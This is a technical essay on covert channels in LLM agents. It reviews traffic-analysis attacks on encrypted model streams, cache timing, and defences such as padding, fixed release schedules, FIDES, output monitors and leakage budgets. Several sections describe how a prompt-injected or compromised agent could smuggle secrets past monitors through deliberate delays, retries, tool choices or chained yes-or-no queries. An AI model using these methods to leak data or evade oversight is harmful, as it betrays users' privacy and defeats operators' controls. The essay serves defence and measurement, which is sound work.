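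Timing also depends on the text. Some services speed up generation by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them in one step, so predictable passages arrive in larger groups. Longer answers also take longer to produce. McDonald and Bar Or describe a 2024 attack that used the total response time to infer the language of a translation. If the assistant sends its email as soon as the model finishes writing, the outsider could measure a similar delay without access to the network.

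Tool calls add a coarser pattern to the traffic. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, recorded one burst when an agent searched the web and another when it summarised the results. An agent that drew a diagram sent a text description, made one slow call to an outside service and then went quiet. Plain conversation produced fairly even traffic.

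### Recognising a topic

McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations about one sensitive subject, the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of the question and sent each one 100 times to 28 hosted models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained three kinds of classifier to separate the two groups using only packet sizes and the gaps between packets, and tested them on phrasings they had not seen.

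A classifier's recall is the share of conversations on the topic that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic. McDonald and Bar Or report precision averaged over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing would score about 50% here because nearly half the conversations were on the topic. The best classifier scored at least 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71%, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

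In real traffic, very few conversations would concern money laundering. If there are *N* unrelated conversations for each one on the topic, a classifier with recall *r* that wrongly flags a share *f* of the unrelated ones has

precision = *r* / (*r* + *Nf*).

McDonald and Bar Or project their results to *N* = 10,000. For 17 models, they report 100% precision while catching 5% to 20% of the target conversations. For GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service, they report precision of about 1%.

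The 100% figures should be read cautiously because the researchers had too few unrelated conversations to measure very rare false alarms. For four models, precision fell from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier had to catch half the target conversations instead of a fifth. By the formula above, a single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated conversations would cause that drop. Even if a classifier correctly rejected all 11,716 unrelated conversations, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.026%, at 95% confidence. With a recall of 20%, its precision at 10,000 to 1 would then be about 7%. McDonald and Bar Or also advise reading these projections conservatively.

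The same classifier would be much more dangerous to someone already under suspicion. If that person had ten unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering, precision would be about 99%. An observer could also wait for several flagged conversations from the same person.

The comparison questions may also have made the task easier. Few random Quora questions are about banking law or fraud, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise legal explanations in general.

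### Recovering the text

Zhang, Wu and colleagues tried to recover whole conversations. Their attacker uses the same service as the victim and first builds a collection of questions, answers and traffic records. NetEcho, their attack program, then works in four steps:

1. It finds the conversations in the collection whose traffic most resembles the victim's.
2. A language model on the attacker's computer writes a new answer in the same vein, choosing only tokens whose lengths fit the victim's packets.
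3. A second model guesses the question that would have led to this answer.
4. The attacker sends the guessed question to the service, compares the new traffic with the victim's and repeats the process up to three times.

The researchers attacked four set-ups based on live DeepSeek and OpenAI models and two that they hosted themselves. The conversations covered ten medical and ten legal topics. Their classifier identified the correct topic 73% to 98% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. In a larger test with 100 legal topics, some far more common than others, it was right 92% of the time for a chatbot and 80% for an API. Every conversation in that test was about one of the 100 topics, so an observer who also had to filter out unrelated traffic would do worse.

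Zhang, Wu and colleagues report that 95% of attacks succeeded, but this is weaker evidence of recovering the wording than it appears, because they count an attack as successful if the recovered conversation is at least 50% similar to the original. The examples found in the first step already score about 69% for medical conversations and 52% for legal ones, averaged over the paper's three measures of similarity. Finding these examples still reveals something about the victim, mainly the subject of the conversation and the form such conversations usually take.

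A character-by-character comparison shows more clearly what NetEcho adds. For legal answers from DeepSeek's chatbot, similarity rose from 0.42 for the retrieved examples to 0.90 for the recovered text. For GPT-4o's API, it reached only 0.49. The DeepSeek result is a serious leak of wording, but neither result shows whether the private details were correct. A reconstructed email could match almost every character and still have the wrong day for the clinic appointment.

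### Recognising agents and their tasks

Zhang, Deng and colleagues studied agents built for particular jobs, such as user-created custom versions of ChatGPT. They wrote prompts that made each agent use its main tools, divided the resulting traffic into short time slices and trained a neural network on the number of packets and bytes in each slice. The network correctly identified which of 50 agents was in use in 86.7% of cases, compared with 2% for random guessing. When the test included agents that the network had not seen in training, the median F1 score stayed above 0.80. The prompts made identification easier, because a user who only chats with a diagram-drawing agent produces much the same traffic as a user chatting with any other agent.

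The choice of agent can itself be private. A person who regularly uses a diagnostic agent may be a doctor or may be ill. Zhang, Deng and colleagues tried to infer which of 12 broad occupational groups people belonged to from the agents they used. Three random guesses would include the right group 25% of the time. The researchers' top three guesses included it for 58.9% of simulated users across all occupations, and for 73.9% of those in occupations with many tasks that language models could help with. The figure was 69.1% for 49 real people, but the researchers relied on these participants' stated preferences and did not intercept their traffic.

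An agent that runs on the user's own computer may send nothing to a hosted model, but an internet provider can still see which servers the agent contacts and when. Jeong and colleagues study this case in *Network-level prompt and trait leakage in local research agents*. For the mailbox assistant, a connection to a clinic's server could reveal more than the size of any packet would.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested whether traffic reveals the model, the kind of request and the task of a team of agents. They recorded 60,000 conversations by sending each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten models. They also recorded several thousand runs in which two to five agents worked on a shared task. They classified the traffic with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

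| Study | What the observer infers | Random guessing | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Wu and colleagues | Which of 10 topics a conversation concerns | 10% | 73–98% |
| Zhang, Deng and colleagues | Which of 50 agents is in use | 2% | 87% |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | Which of 10 models is answering | 10% | 96% |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | Which of 6 kinds of request the user made | 17% | 67% |
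| Pouryousef and colleagues | Which of 10 tasks a team of agents is doing | 10% | 85–86% |

The figures for Pouryousef and colleagues come from their detailed results. Their abstract gives higher figures, including 76.7% for the kind of request and 90.7% for team tasks.

Two of their tests matter most for agents. In the first, an observer could identify the team's task 54% to 59% of the time from the timing of the traffic alone, without any features based on size or volume. In the second, an observer who saw only one agent's traffic was right 66.5% to 78% of the time, depending on how the agents were organised. A classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when it was trained on one way of organising a team and tested on another, so an attacker would need to know or copy the victim's set-up.

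Pouryousef and colleagues ran downloaded models on their own server, despite the word "cloud" in their title. The agent teams all used one small model, and the researchers recorded the teams' traffic inside the machine, where there was no internet delay. Every recording belonged to one of the known categories, and they did not test padding. The benchmark therefore shows that the leak comes from streaming and multi-step work in general rather than from one company's service. It cannot show how exposed customers of commercial services are today.

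Together, these studies make it prudent to assume that an eavesdropper can learn what kind of work an agent is doing if its traffic is unprotected. They give much weaker evidence that someone could search a whole country's traffic for a rare subject. In the running example, the eavesdropper might learn that the assistant is reading mail and looking things up, or that a streamed answer concerns an illness, but nobody has shown that they could learn about the appointment on Thursday.

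### What providers have changed

The usual fix is to pad each packet with a random amount of meaningless text, so that its size no longer reveals the token's length. Cloudflare did this in March 2024, after the attack by Weiss and colleagues. Starting in June 2025, McDonald and Bar Or told providers about their own attack. By their account, OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to do so, and several never answered. The scores for the 28 models date from before these fixes, so they overstate the risk for customers of the companies that deployed them.

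McDonald and Bar Or tested padding on Azure with Microsoft's protection switched on and off, and simulated two other defences on recorded traffic:

| Defence | Model | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o-mini on Azure | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding dummy packets | GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

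They chose GPT-4o-mini for this comparison because it was hard to protect. For most of the other models they tested, sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. Dummy packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

Random padding lowers the score only slightly because it just adds noise. An answer with several hundred tokens still gives the observer several hundred noisy readings, and the gaps between packets are unchanged. But a small fall in the score can matter a lot when the topic is rare. In the main test, the attack scored 93.4% against GPT-4o-mini on Azure, but even without padding its projected precision was only 2.3% at a recall of 10%. This supports McDonald and Bar Or's view that padding probably makes their attack impractical for now.

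How much padding helps also depends on how much the remaining timing reveals. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found in simulations that padding reduced the accuracy of topic recognition to the level possible from timing alone. That level was about 11% for the set-ups using OpenAI's model, which is little better than chance, but for DeepSeek it was about 73% on medical topics and 54% on legal ones.

An operator can also undo a provider's protection. A company that builds a chatbot on a padded API usually removes the padding before streaming the text to its own users, often one token at a time. An eavesdropper near the user sees this second, unpadded stream. Of the seven common set-ups that Zhang, Wu and colleagues examined, only the large vendors' own chatbots, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, both padded packets and grouped tokens. NetEcho was not tested on those chatbots. Sources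 also disagree about which providers pad their APIs. Zhang, Wu and colleagues knew of no provider except Cloudflare that claimed to do so, while McDonald and Bar Or cite a change to OpenAI's programming library that adds padding. An operator should therefore record and inspect the traffic of its own installation.

### Shared caches

A cache can leak data to someone who never sees the victim's traffic. A service may store the results of processing the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. It may also store whole answers and return them for questions with a similar meaning. Either kind of reuse makes the reply faster. If customers share the cache, an attacker can send a guess and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that someone else recently sent similar text.

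McDonald and Bar Or credit Zheng and colleagues with demonstrating this in 2024. Their attacker could infer the content or meaning of other users' stored prompts, but only when sharing a server with the victim. The result concerns 2024 systems and does not show how any provider's cache works now. McDonald and Bar Or inserted random spaces into their own questions so that stored results would not distort their timings.

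A cache that matches the beginnings of texts works as an oracle much like Vaudenay's padding check, because an attacker who can confirm the start of a text can extend the guess piece by piece. This is harder when the attacker cannot tell from a fast reply whose text matched. The attacker's own guess may also enter the cache, and a repeated test would then get a fast reply whatever the victim sent.

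Padding has no effect on this leak, because the attacker is timing replies to their own questions. A separate cache for each customer removes the signal between customers. Employees of the same company might still share a cache, so an operator should ask the provider who shares it and how long it keeps entries.

### When the agent controls its own delays

All these attacks rely on traffic from ordinary use, and Pouryousef and colleagues state that the attacker controls neither end of the connection. If the assistant reads the four-digit door code in the worker's mailbox but never mentions it, the code has almost no effect on the size or timing of the traffic, so a classifier can't learn to infer the code from them. But a compromised agent could make the traffic reveal the code by making its delays depend on it.

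The traffic studies show that an eavesdropper could see such delays. Pouryousef and colleagues could partly tell models apart by typical gaps of 19 to 52 milliseconds between packets, and Zhang, Deng and colleagues could see the pauses around tool calls despite the encryption. A model under prompt injection may be able to choose a slower tool, make an extra call or write a longer answer, though it cannot set the speed of the provider's hardware. These choices can change the timing by whole seconds. If an agent made ten tool calls in a task and an observer could reliably tell a short pause from a long one after each, the pauses could carry up to ten bits, so two such tasks would be enough to send the door code.

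That figure is an upper limit. None of the traffic studies measured how accurately a live model can follow instructions to vary its timing, how many errors the observer would make, or whether the operator would notice. The closest evidence is the four-reference test by Liang and colleagues, in which timing revealed the right reference about twice as often as random guessing would. But the observer in that test owned the website and was not intercepting encrypted traffic.

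The results of the padding tests do not apply to a compromised agent either. Padding hides the length of a token, and sending five tokens at a time blurs gaps of a few milliseconds, but a pause of several seconds remains visible even when both defenses are used. To close this channel, the operator has to prevent the agent from controlling when its messages are sent, for example by releasing them on a fixed schedule.

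## Defences that narrow the channels and what they cost

A fixed release schedule takes away an agent's control over delays, but the agent can still signal through errors, retries, choices and silence. Operators have four main ways to narrow these channels, most of which make the assistant slower or less helpful. Researchers have measured only some of these drawbacks.

| Method | What the operator does | What can still carry information |
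|---|---|---|
| Uniform outcomes | Gives one reply for every failure and makes the same calls in every run | Whether the task succeeded |
| Fixed schedule | Decides in advance when messages leave | The content of messages, and any gaps in the schedule |
| Limited output types | Lets the model that makes decisions learn only a yes or no, or one item from a short list | A few bits per answer |
| Metered release | Estimates how much each message reveals and stops at a limit | Anything below the limit, and anything the meter misses |

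### One error reply

Suppose the mailbox assistant passes on three different errors: a double booking, an unavailable calendar and a private entry. If it instead answers "I can't confirm that time" in all three cases, an outsider can't tell them apart. The outsider can still distinguish this answer from an acceptance, so each reply can reveal up to one bit.

Uniform errors must also hide the cause of a failure from the model, because its next action might depend on that cause. FIDES and KAIROS both tell the model when they have blocked a call, which helps it finish the rest of the task. Without that information, the model may repeat a forbidden call or give up on a task it could have finished. Nobody has measured how many tasks agents fail for this reason.

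Uniform errors also make debugging harder. The operator can record the real cause in an internal log that neither the model nor the outsider can read. But a user who reports a problem can say only when it happened, so an engineer has to look up the cause in the log.

### Fixed retries and batched calls

Retries are often part of an agent's instructions. Costa and colleagues told one of their test agents to try again with a modified query whenever a tool returned no results. This is sensible advice, but it makes the number of searches depend on what the data contains.

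An operator can instead fix the number of attempts. In the earlier example, the calendar lookup timed out on 10% of ordinary Thursdays and 50% of Thursdays with a clinic appointment. If the software always makes three attempts, even when the first succeeds, the outsider always logs three visits. But all three lookups fail on 12.5% of Thursdays with an appointment and only 0.1% of the others, so a missing answer is still evidence of an appointment. Ten attempts would reduce the 12.5% to 0.1%, but the software would then make ten visits where one is usually enough. This defence works only for calls that are safe to repeat, which rules out actions such as sending an invitation.

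Batching hides the number and order of calls only if the batch is the same in every run. For example, the assistant could look up the whole week whenever someone proposes a meeting, even if the email mentions only Thursday. It would then read more private data than it needs, which could make a later leak worse. But batching may save time. Costa and colleagues suggest it to speed up FIDES, because their version issues one query and one tool call at a time.

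Some tasks, such as forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague, can be solved with the same sequence of tool calls whatever the data contains. Costa and colleagues call these tasks *data independent*. By their count, 95% of the office tasks in AgentDojo are data independent, as are 90% of the travel tasks, 57% of the Slack tasks and 56% of the banking tasks. For data-independent tasks, an operator could in principle fix the sequence before the agent reads anything private, so that the choice, number and order of calls reveal nothing. Answering the outsider's email about Thursday is not data independent, because the right reply depends on the calendar.

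### Releasing messages on a schedule

The simplest schedule rounds sending times up to the next full minute, which hides small timing differences but not large ones. If the assistant's replies become ready at random points within a minute, a half-minute delay pushes half of them into the next minute. Metere found that rounding alone left about a fifth of his timing channel open.

His strongest setting, paced release, keeps messages at least one interval apart, and in his test it left no measurable signal. It works if messages are always waiting to go out. Otherwise, with a one-minute interval, the agent could send one message after a minute and the next after three. Both gaps satisfy the rule, but an observer can tell them apart. The observer can also see when the agent sends nothing.

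Closing this gap requires sending a filler message in every interval when the agent has nothing to send. Metere's monitor can do this, but the feature is off by default because he considers it intrusive. An agent with 20 real messages a day and a one-minute schedule would need 1,420 fillers. This is feasible on the encrypted connection between the worker and the assistant, where software at the other end can discard them, but not for email to strangers. For email, the operator could instead answer each incoming message exactly two minutes after it arrives, sending a stock acknowledgement if the real reply isn't ready. An observer could then learn at most one bit from the timing of each exchange, which is whether the reply was ready.

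### Predictive mitigation

A fixed delay has to be long enough for the slowest reply, so it wastes time on all the others. Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010) proposed a schedule that adjusts itself in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*. Their mitigator sits between a program and its observers and delays each output until a predicted time. As long as every output is ready by its predicted time, the timing reveals nothing about how long the work took. If an output is late, the mitigator switches to a slower schedule, and the observer learns that the prediction failed. Askarov and colleagues report that this approach can meet any chosen limit on timing leakage, with a trade-off in performance.

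*Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* adapts the idea to systems that answer requests. The predicted release time for request *i* is

max(time the request arrives, time the system is free) + predicted working time.

In the variant called fast doubling, the predicted working time is always a power of two. Suppose the assistant uses a similar rule. It starts by releasing every reply after 30 seconds, doubles the wait whenever a reply isn't ready, and has every reply ready within 32 minutes. The wait can then double at most six times. Over 1,000 replies, the number of patterns an observer could see is

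(1,006 × 1,005 × 1,004 × 1,003 × 1,002 × 1,001) / 720,

which corresponds to about 50 bits. If each reply could instead be either prompt or late, the same 1,000 replies could carry up to 1,000 bits.

Limiting the leak to 50 bits is a good result for a 256-bit key but not for a four-digit door code. Even one doubling can carry about 10 bits, because the observer sees which of the 1,000 replies caused it. A compromised agent could choose that reply based on the door code. An honest agent can also leak rare facts. If only the clinic's scanned letters take longer than predicted, the first doubling reveals the appointment.

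Replies can also become very slow, taking 32 minutes each after six doublings. An operator can keep separate predictions for different types of request, so that one slow type doesn't delay the rest. *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* notes that a single penalty shared by all types gives a tighter limit on leakage but can perform badly.

### Random delay or a fixed time

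Random delays are easier to add than a schedule, and Metere presents them as a low-overhead option that can always stay on. But they only add noise, and Kocher found them a weak defence, as did AlFardan and Paterson.

The difference is large in the mailbox example. Suppose a reply normally takes 30 seconds, or 60 if the assistant has read the clinic's letter, and the operator adds a random delay of up to five minutes, with every length equally likely. A reply that arrives within 60 seconds shows that the assistant hasn't read the letter, and one that takes more than five and a half minutes shows that it has. One reply in ten falls into one of these ranges. An observer who can repeat the question would need about 30 replies to reach an error rate of 2%, ignoring small variations in the assistant's speed.

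The random delay adds two and a half minutes to the average reply. Holding every reply until the two-minute mark would add at most 90 seconds and remove the signal completely, as long as the reply is always ready by then. If an operator is willing to accept delay, a fixed release time is usually better than a random one.

Metere's image experiments show the same weakness in random changes to content. He hid bits in one colour of an image and had the monitor alter one of the three colours at random for each pixel. The receiver still read 83% of the bits correctly. If a defence leaves a share *u* of the hidden bits untouched, the receiver reads a bit correctly with probability 0.5 + 0.5*u*. Accuracy fell to chance only when the monitor treated every pixel in the same way.

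Real systems may not behave as regularly as these examples assume. Cock, Ge and colleagues studied seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel. They consider timing channels still beyond formal analysis, although a well-designed kernel can be proved free of storage channels. They collected 2,000 hours of observations to measure two timing channels and several defences, including releasing server responses at predetermined times. An operator who relies on another company's model has even less information to reason from and will also need to measure channels and defences.

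### Limiting what the model can learn

In FIDES, the model that plans the tool calls can avoid reading an email itself. It asks an isolated second model, which has no tools, a question about the email and specifies the form of the answer. Constrained decoding, which prevents a model from producing any output outside a given format, enforces that form. Costa and colleagues order the forms by how much information they can carry:

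yes or no ⊑ one item from a fixed list ⊑ free text.

FIDES attaches this type to the answer's security label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer derived from a stranger's email and reject free text. Suppose the worker asks the assistant to create a calendar event if an email contains a meeting request. The isolated model first answers yes or no. If the answer is yes, it extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar without seeing the contents.

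Costa and colleagues use these types mainly to limit how much a stranger's text can influence the agent, but the types can also limit leaks. If the planning model has received only one bit about the calendar, its later errors, delays and choices together cannot reveal more than that bit about it. The operator therefore doesn't have to find every channel first. This limit does not cover the isolated model's own running time, which may be longer for a long letter.

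The limit depends on the length of the list. A choice among three tasks carries at most 1.6 bits, but a choice from a list of all 10,000 door codes would reveal the whole code in one answer. In FIDES the planning model specifies the form, so an operator who relies on FIDES to prevent leaks should cap the length of the list.

Repeated answers are a greater problem. When FIDES combines two labels, it takes the less restrictive of their types, so combining "yes or no" with "yes or no" gives "yes or no" again. The planning model could therefore learn the door code by asking 14 yes-or-no questions that each halve the remaining possibilities, and the answers together would still be labelled "yes or no". The types limit only what each answer can reveal, so an operator also has to count the answers about each secret.

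### What FIDES cost on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, set in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. To measure security, they paired each task with every attack goal in the same environment. They used one attack template, in which the attacker knows the agent's tools and plants instructions to use them. They labelled a data field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it. They averaged all results over five runs.

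The basic agent in this comparison puts every tool result directly into the model's context. The completion rates are averages of the four environments, using GPT-4o and no attacks:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, without policy checks | 152 | 84% |
| Basic, with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, without policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

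The policy checks stopped every attack, whichever agent they protected. FIDES recovered some of the tasks that the checks had blocked, about 8 percentage points on average, but its completion rate was still 34 points lower than an unprotected agent's. This was partly because GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the isolated model. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's completion rate was 16 points higher than that of the basic agent with checks. GPT-4o and o1 both date from 2024, so the loss may be smaller with current models.

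The attack counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues read and judged to be harmless or wrongly scored. Some of these were messages that the policy allowed, such as Slack posts without links. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of forbidden actions, but a permitted message can also reveal private data.

AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries out a forbidden task, so the results provide no evidence about one-bit leaks. The tested version also left out constrained decoding, which Costa and colleagues found unnecessary for most of the tasks, so the limited types did not contribute to the results. It hid only untrusted data from the model, and private data that was trusted stayed visible.

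### Metering outgoing messages

Metere's monitor passes every outgoing message through ten stages, each of which can let it through, rewrite it, delay it or cancel it. Some stages remove places to hide data, such as invisible characters or the order of fields in a structured message. Others look for passwords and random-looking text, replace synonyms with a standard word, or control timing. The monitor also estimates how much data each message could be hiding and counts that against a budget for the message's destination. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. The estimates are deliberately high, so a harmless attachment can use up the budget too.

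To test the monitor, Metere wrote programs that hide random bits in messages and others that try to recover them. He ran 20 trials for each channel and setting and estimated the mutual information between the hidden and recovered bits, correcting for the upward bias that small samples cause.

By default, only the monitor's stages that remove invisible or plainly useless content, or block recognisable credentials, act on messages. The others record what they would have done. With these defaults, the monitor completely closed five of the nine content channels in the published table and left the other four fully open, although it flagged every attempt. Metere reports a mean reduction of 60.2%, which the published rows do not reproduce. The nine content channels average 55.6%, and the table lists ten channels, including timing, whereas he says the mean covers eleven.

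With every stage active, the reduction was 100% on every text and timing channel. That is a good result for the hiding methods he tried, but he works for the company Enclawed and tested his own monitor against his own encoders. Twenty trials per channel are also too few to distinguish a closed channel from a very weak one.

The 100% figure does not cover the signals that matter most for the mailbox assistant. The rewriting stages preserve a message's meaning, so they would also preserve the choice between accepting Thursday and proposing Friday. The monitor estimates hidden information from features such as randomness in the text, and its estimate for two short stock replies would probably be close to zero. Metere concedes that the choice to send or not send a message also still carries one bit.

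Metere doesn't report how many legitimate messages the full setting would disrupt. He makes it optional because it may rewrite or block content such as long code listings and data files, and because paced release slows interactive use.

### What a leakage budget costs

In *MNC*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how a budget affects an agent's work. MNC, short for minimum-necessary communication, controls what agents in a team tell each other. In their example, one agent knows why a person is unavailable, but the agent arranging the meeting needs only a free time. The application supplies several possible messages, from a full explanation to a bare confirmation. MNC selects the one with the lowest estimated risk among those that let the recipient do its job.

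A version with a ledger also accounts for past messages. It adds up how much each new message raises the estimated risk and never lets the total exceed a budget *B*, which is a risk score, not a number of bits. If no message fits within the budget, the system can pass the private work to a trusted component, ask the user or abstain.

Xu and colleagues ran 200 scenarios on each of three small open models for every budget. They measured leakage as the gain in accuracy when an attacker sees the internal messages, tool calls and memory as well as the public result. The table gives the gain for the most successful of five attackers:

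| Budget *B* | Tasks completed | Attacker's gain | Runs in which the system abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.1% | 1.2 points | 24.6% |
| 0.2 | 49.2% | 2.1 points | 17.1% |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 3.5 points | 9.4% |
| 1.0 | 56.7% | 4.8 points | 5.2% |
| 2.0 | 56.5% | 6.2 points | 4.7% |

Tightening the budget from 1.0 to 0.1 cut the leak by three quarters and lowered task success by about 15 points. Raising it from 1.0 to 2.0 increased the leak without increasing the number of tasks completed.

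In the main comparison, most of the improvement came from choosing shorter messages. Agents that shared everything completed 37.3% of tasks and gave the attacker a gain of 32.6 points. MNC without a ledger completed 56.7%, with a gain of 3.5 points. Adding the ledger reduced the gain to 2.6 points but lowered task success to 47.3%. Also adding the trusted component reduced the gain to 1.7 points and task success to 37.8%. The trusted component often completed its part of the task, but the other agents couldn't use its answer. Failures to replan rose from 102 with neither addition to 293 with both.

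The two sets of results disagree. Xu and colleagues chose 0.5 as the standard budget, and task success at that budget is 54.8% in the table, but it is 47.3% in the main comparison for the version with a ledger. The ledger therefore reduced task success by either about 2 or about 9 percentage points.

A budget can also leak private data. If the data determines how quickly the assistant uses up its budget, an outsider can learn something from when the assistant stops answering. MNC deducts from the budget only for messages it releases, but one of the five attackers could see failures and budget outcomes, so the measured gains partly account for this leak. An operator could avoid the problem by deducting the same amount for every two-outcome decision, including a decision to stay silent. The budget would then run out after a fixed number of decisions, whatever the data. With eight such decisions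 about the door code, an outsider could narrow it down to about 39 possibilities and would have a 2.6% chance of guessing it in one try.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Fixed tests can make a defence look much stronger than it is against an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and looks for a way around it. For example, the consent-checking defence that Shim and colleagues tested leaked far more under their new attacks than under those it was built to resist.

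In Metere's image tests, slightly reducing the precision of each colour destroyed everything hidden in the lowest bit, but data hidden in the next bit up survived intact. His default setting stops both methods. He acknowledges that a sender could succeed again by moving up one more bit, and that each further reduction in precision makes the picture visibly worse.

Enforcement outside the model is harder to get around because an attacker cannot override a fixed rule with persuasive text. FlowSeal, the defence by Shim and colleagues, checks every attempt to write or share data, regardless of the agent's model's output. It leaked 0% to 3.3% of private items across eight attacks and retained 72.4% utility on ordinary tasks, slightly below the 75.9% for the best competing defence. But FlowSeal still relies on a second model's judgement, and its designers wrote three of the eight attacks and excluded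 prompt injection and traffic analysis.

For FIDES, the proof of explicit secrecy matters more than the attack template, because it covers attacks nobody has tried. But the proof permits implicit flows, and an adaptive attacker would use those instead of the forbidden calls. To test for this, researchers would need to plant a known secret, give the attacker full knowledge of the schedule, the error replies and the budget, let the attacker adapt to the agent's behaviour over many sessions, and count the bits recovered. None of the tests of FIDES, Metere's monitor or MNC did all of this.

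## Listing and governing every outbound channel

A defence can narrow only the channels that somebody has identified. A fixed release schedule does not cover a website visit that the operator has forgotten, and a leakage budget limits only the messages counted against it. Designers of secure operating systems had the same problem in the 1980s and developed a systematic way to list a system's channels before deciding how to handle each one.

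### Kemmerer's shared resource matrix

In *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983), Kemmerer observed that people mostly searched for covert channels informally, which gave little assurance that they had found them all. His method uses a table in which each row is an attribute of something that several processes share, such as whether a file is locked. Each column is an operation, such as reading or locking a file. The analyst goes through the description of every operation, marking R where it references an attribute and M where it modifies one.

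A row that contains both an M and an R may be a channel. Kemmerer requires four conditions for a storage channel:

1. The sender and the receiver have access to the same attribute.
2. The sender can make it change.
3. The receiver can detect the change.
4. Some mechanism starts the exchange and keeps events in the right order.

For a timing channel, both sides also need a clock or another time reference, and the sender must be able to change how long the receiver waits. Analysts can quickly discard rows that fail the first three conditions for a storage channel, but finding a realistic way to meet the fourth takes imagination and knowledge of the system.

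An operation can also depend on data that it never reads directly. Suppose the mailbox assistant summarises a letter from the clinic on Monday, saves the summary in its memory and consults that note when writing a reply on Tuesday:

| Attribute | Summarise letter | Write reply |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the letter | R | (R) |
| Note in memory | M | R |
| Outgoing reply | | M |

Writing the reply involves referencing only the note, but the note came from the letter, so Kemmerer's method adds the R in brackets. The analyst repeats this step until nothing is left to add, which gives the table's *transitive closure*.

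For an ordinary agent, this step fills most of the table, because every earlier tool result can affect the next action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term "label explosion" for the same problem with security labels. The table becomes informative again if the operator separates the data. For example, the part of the assistant that answers strangers could have a calendar tool that returns only "free" or "taken".

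Kemmerer warns that analyzing a written description or formal specification cannot reveal every channel, so analysts should repeat the work on the program's code. But a language model has no readable code that shows which data will influence an action. Timing channels need extra care. Kemmerer gives criteria for them, but *Detecting Covert Channels*, a University of Texas lecture, states that the table works only for storage channels. Error messages are easy to forget, and Millen (1987) lists access-denial messages as a source of information that access controls do not cover.

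### How much leakage the Orange Book tolerated

Kemmerer used a channel's bandwidth to decide whether to block it, add noise or ignore it. The US Department of Defense suggested thresholds in *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book:

| Rate | Guidance | Reason given | Time to release a 256-bit key at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
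| Above 100 bits per second | Too high for a secure system | Many computer terminals ran at about this speed | 2.6 seconds |
| Below 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most environments | Reducing such channels could be very expensive | 4.3 minutes |
| Above 1 bit in 10 seconds | Provide a way to audit the channel where possible | Auditing need not slow the system | 43 minutes |

The last figure is 256 × 10 = 2,560 seconds. At the same rate, the four-digit door code would take 140 seconds and a yes-or-no diagnosis 10 seconds. The thresholds reflect the speed of terminals and the cost of repairs, and don't depend on a secret's size or value.

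They are even less suitable for agents, which are slow. If the mailbox assistant replies every half minute and reveals one bit each time, it leaks at a third of the audit threshold. The guideline would not require an operator to audit this channel, even though an outsider could learn the door code in seven minutes and a key in just over two hours. Operators of agents should instead limit the total number of bits that can leak about each secret.

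The US National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) explains how to do the analysis that the Orange Book required. It covers both the shared resource matrix and noninterference analysis. Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) had tried both methods on the design of a real system, the Honeywell Secure Ada Target, and found strengths and weaknesses in each.

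The 1993 guide also distinguishes potential channels, which appear in the analysis, from real ones, which someone can use on the actual system. The number of retries is a potential channel in any agent, but it becomes a real one only if failures depend on private data and an outsider can count the attempts. The guide considers aggregated channels too, in which a sender uses several at once, so an operator should also assess rows in combination.

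### An inventory for the mailbox assistant

Suppose the assistant answers five meeting requests a day. It can write to 16 addresses and open up to three links in each email, trying each link up to three times. The table shows the most each channel could reveal before the operator adds controls. "Unlimited" means the channel can carry free text.

| Channel | Private data it can depend on | Who observes it | Most bits per use | Rate |
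|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message content | Anything the assistant has read | The recipient | Unlimited | 5 a day |
| Recipient | Names and addresses in the mailbox | Whoever reads the 16 mailboxes | 4 | 5 a day |
| Errors | Calendar entries, or whether a record exists | The sender | 2, for three errors or none | 5 a day |
| Retries | Whatever makes a lookup fail | The website's owner | 2, for zero to three visits | 15 links a day |
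| Timing | How much the assistant read before replying | The sender, or anyone on the network | 1 for prompt or late, more with finer readings | 5 a day |
| Order | Which link seemed most relevant | The owner of the linked pages | 2.6, for three links | 5 a day |
| Name lookups | Anything the agent can write into a site's name | The name server's operator | Hundreds | Every new connection |
| Logs | The inputs and results of tool calls | Staff and the logging supplier | Unlimited | Every call |
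| Billing | Amount of text read and number of model calls | Whoever sees the bill | 10, for 1,000 possible totals | Monthly |
| Approval prompts | The action the agent proposes | The person who approves it | Unlimited | Every risky action |
| Shared caches | Text the service has recently processed | Other users timing their own requests | 1 per guess | As often as the service permits |
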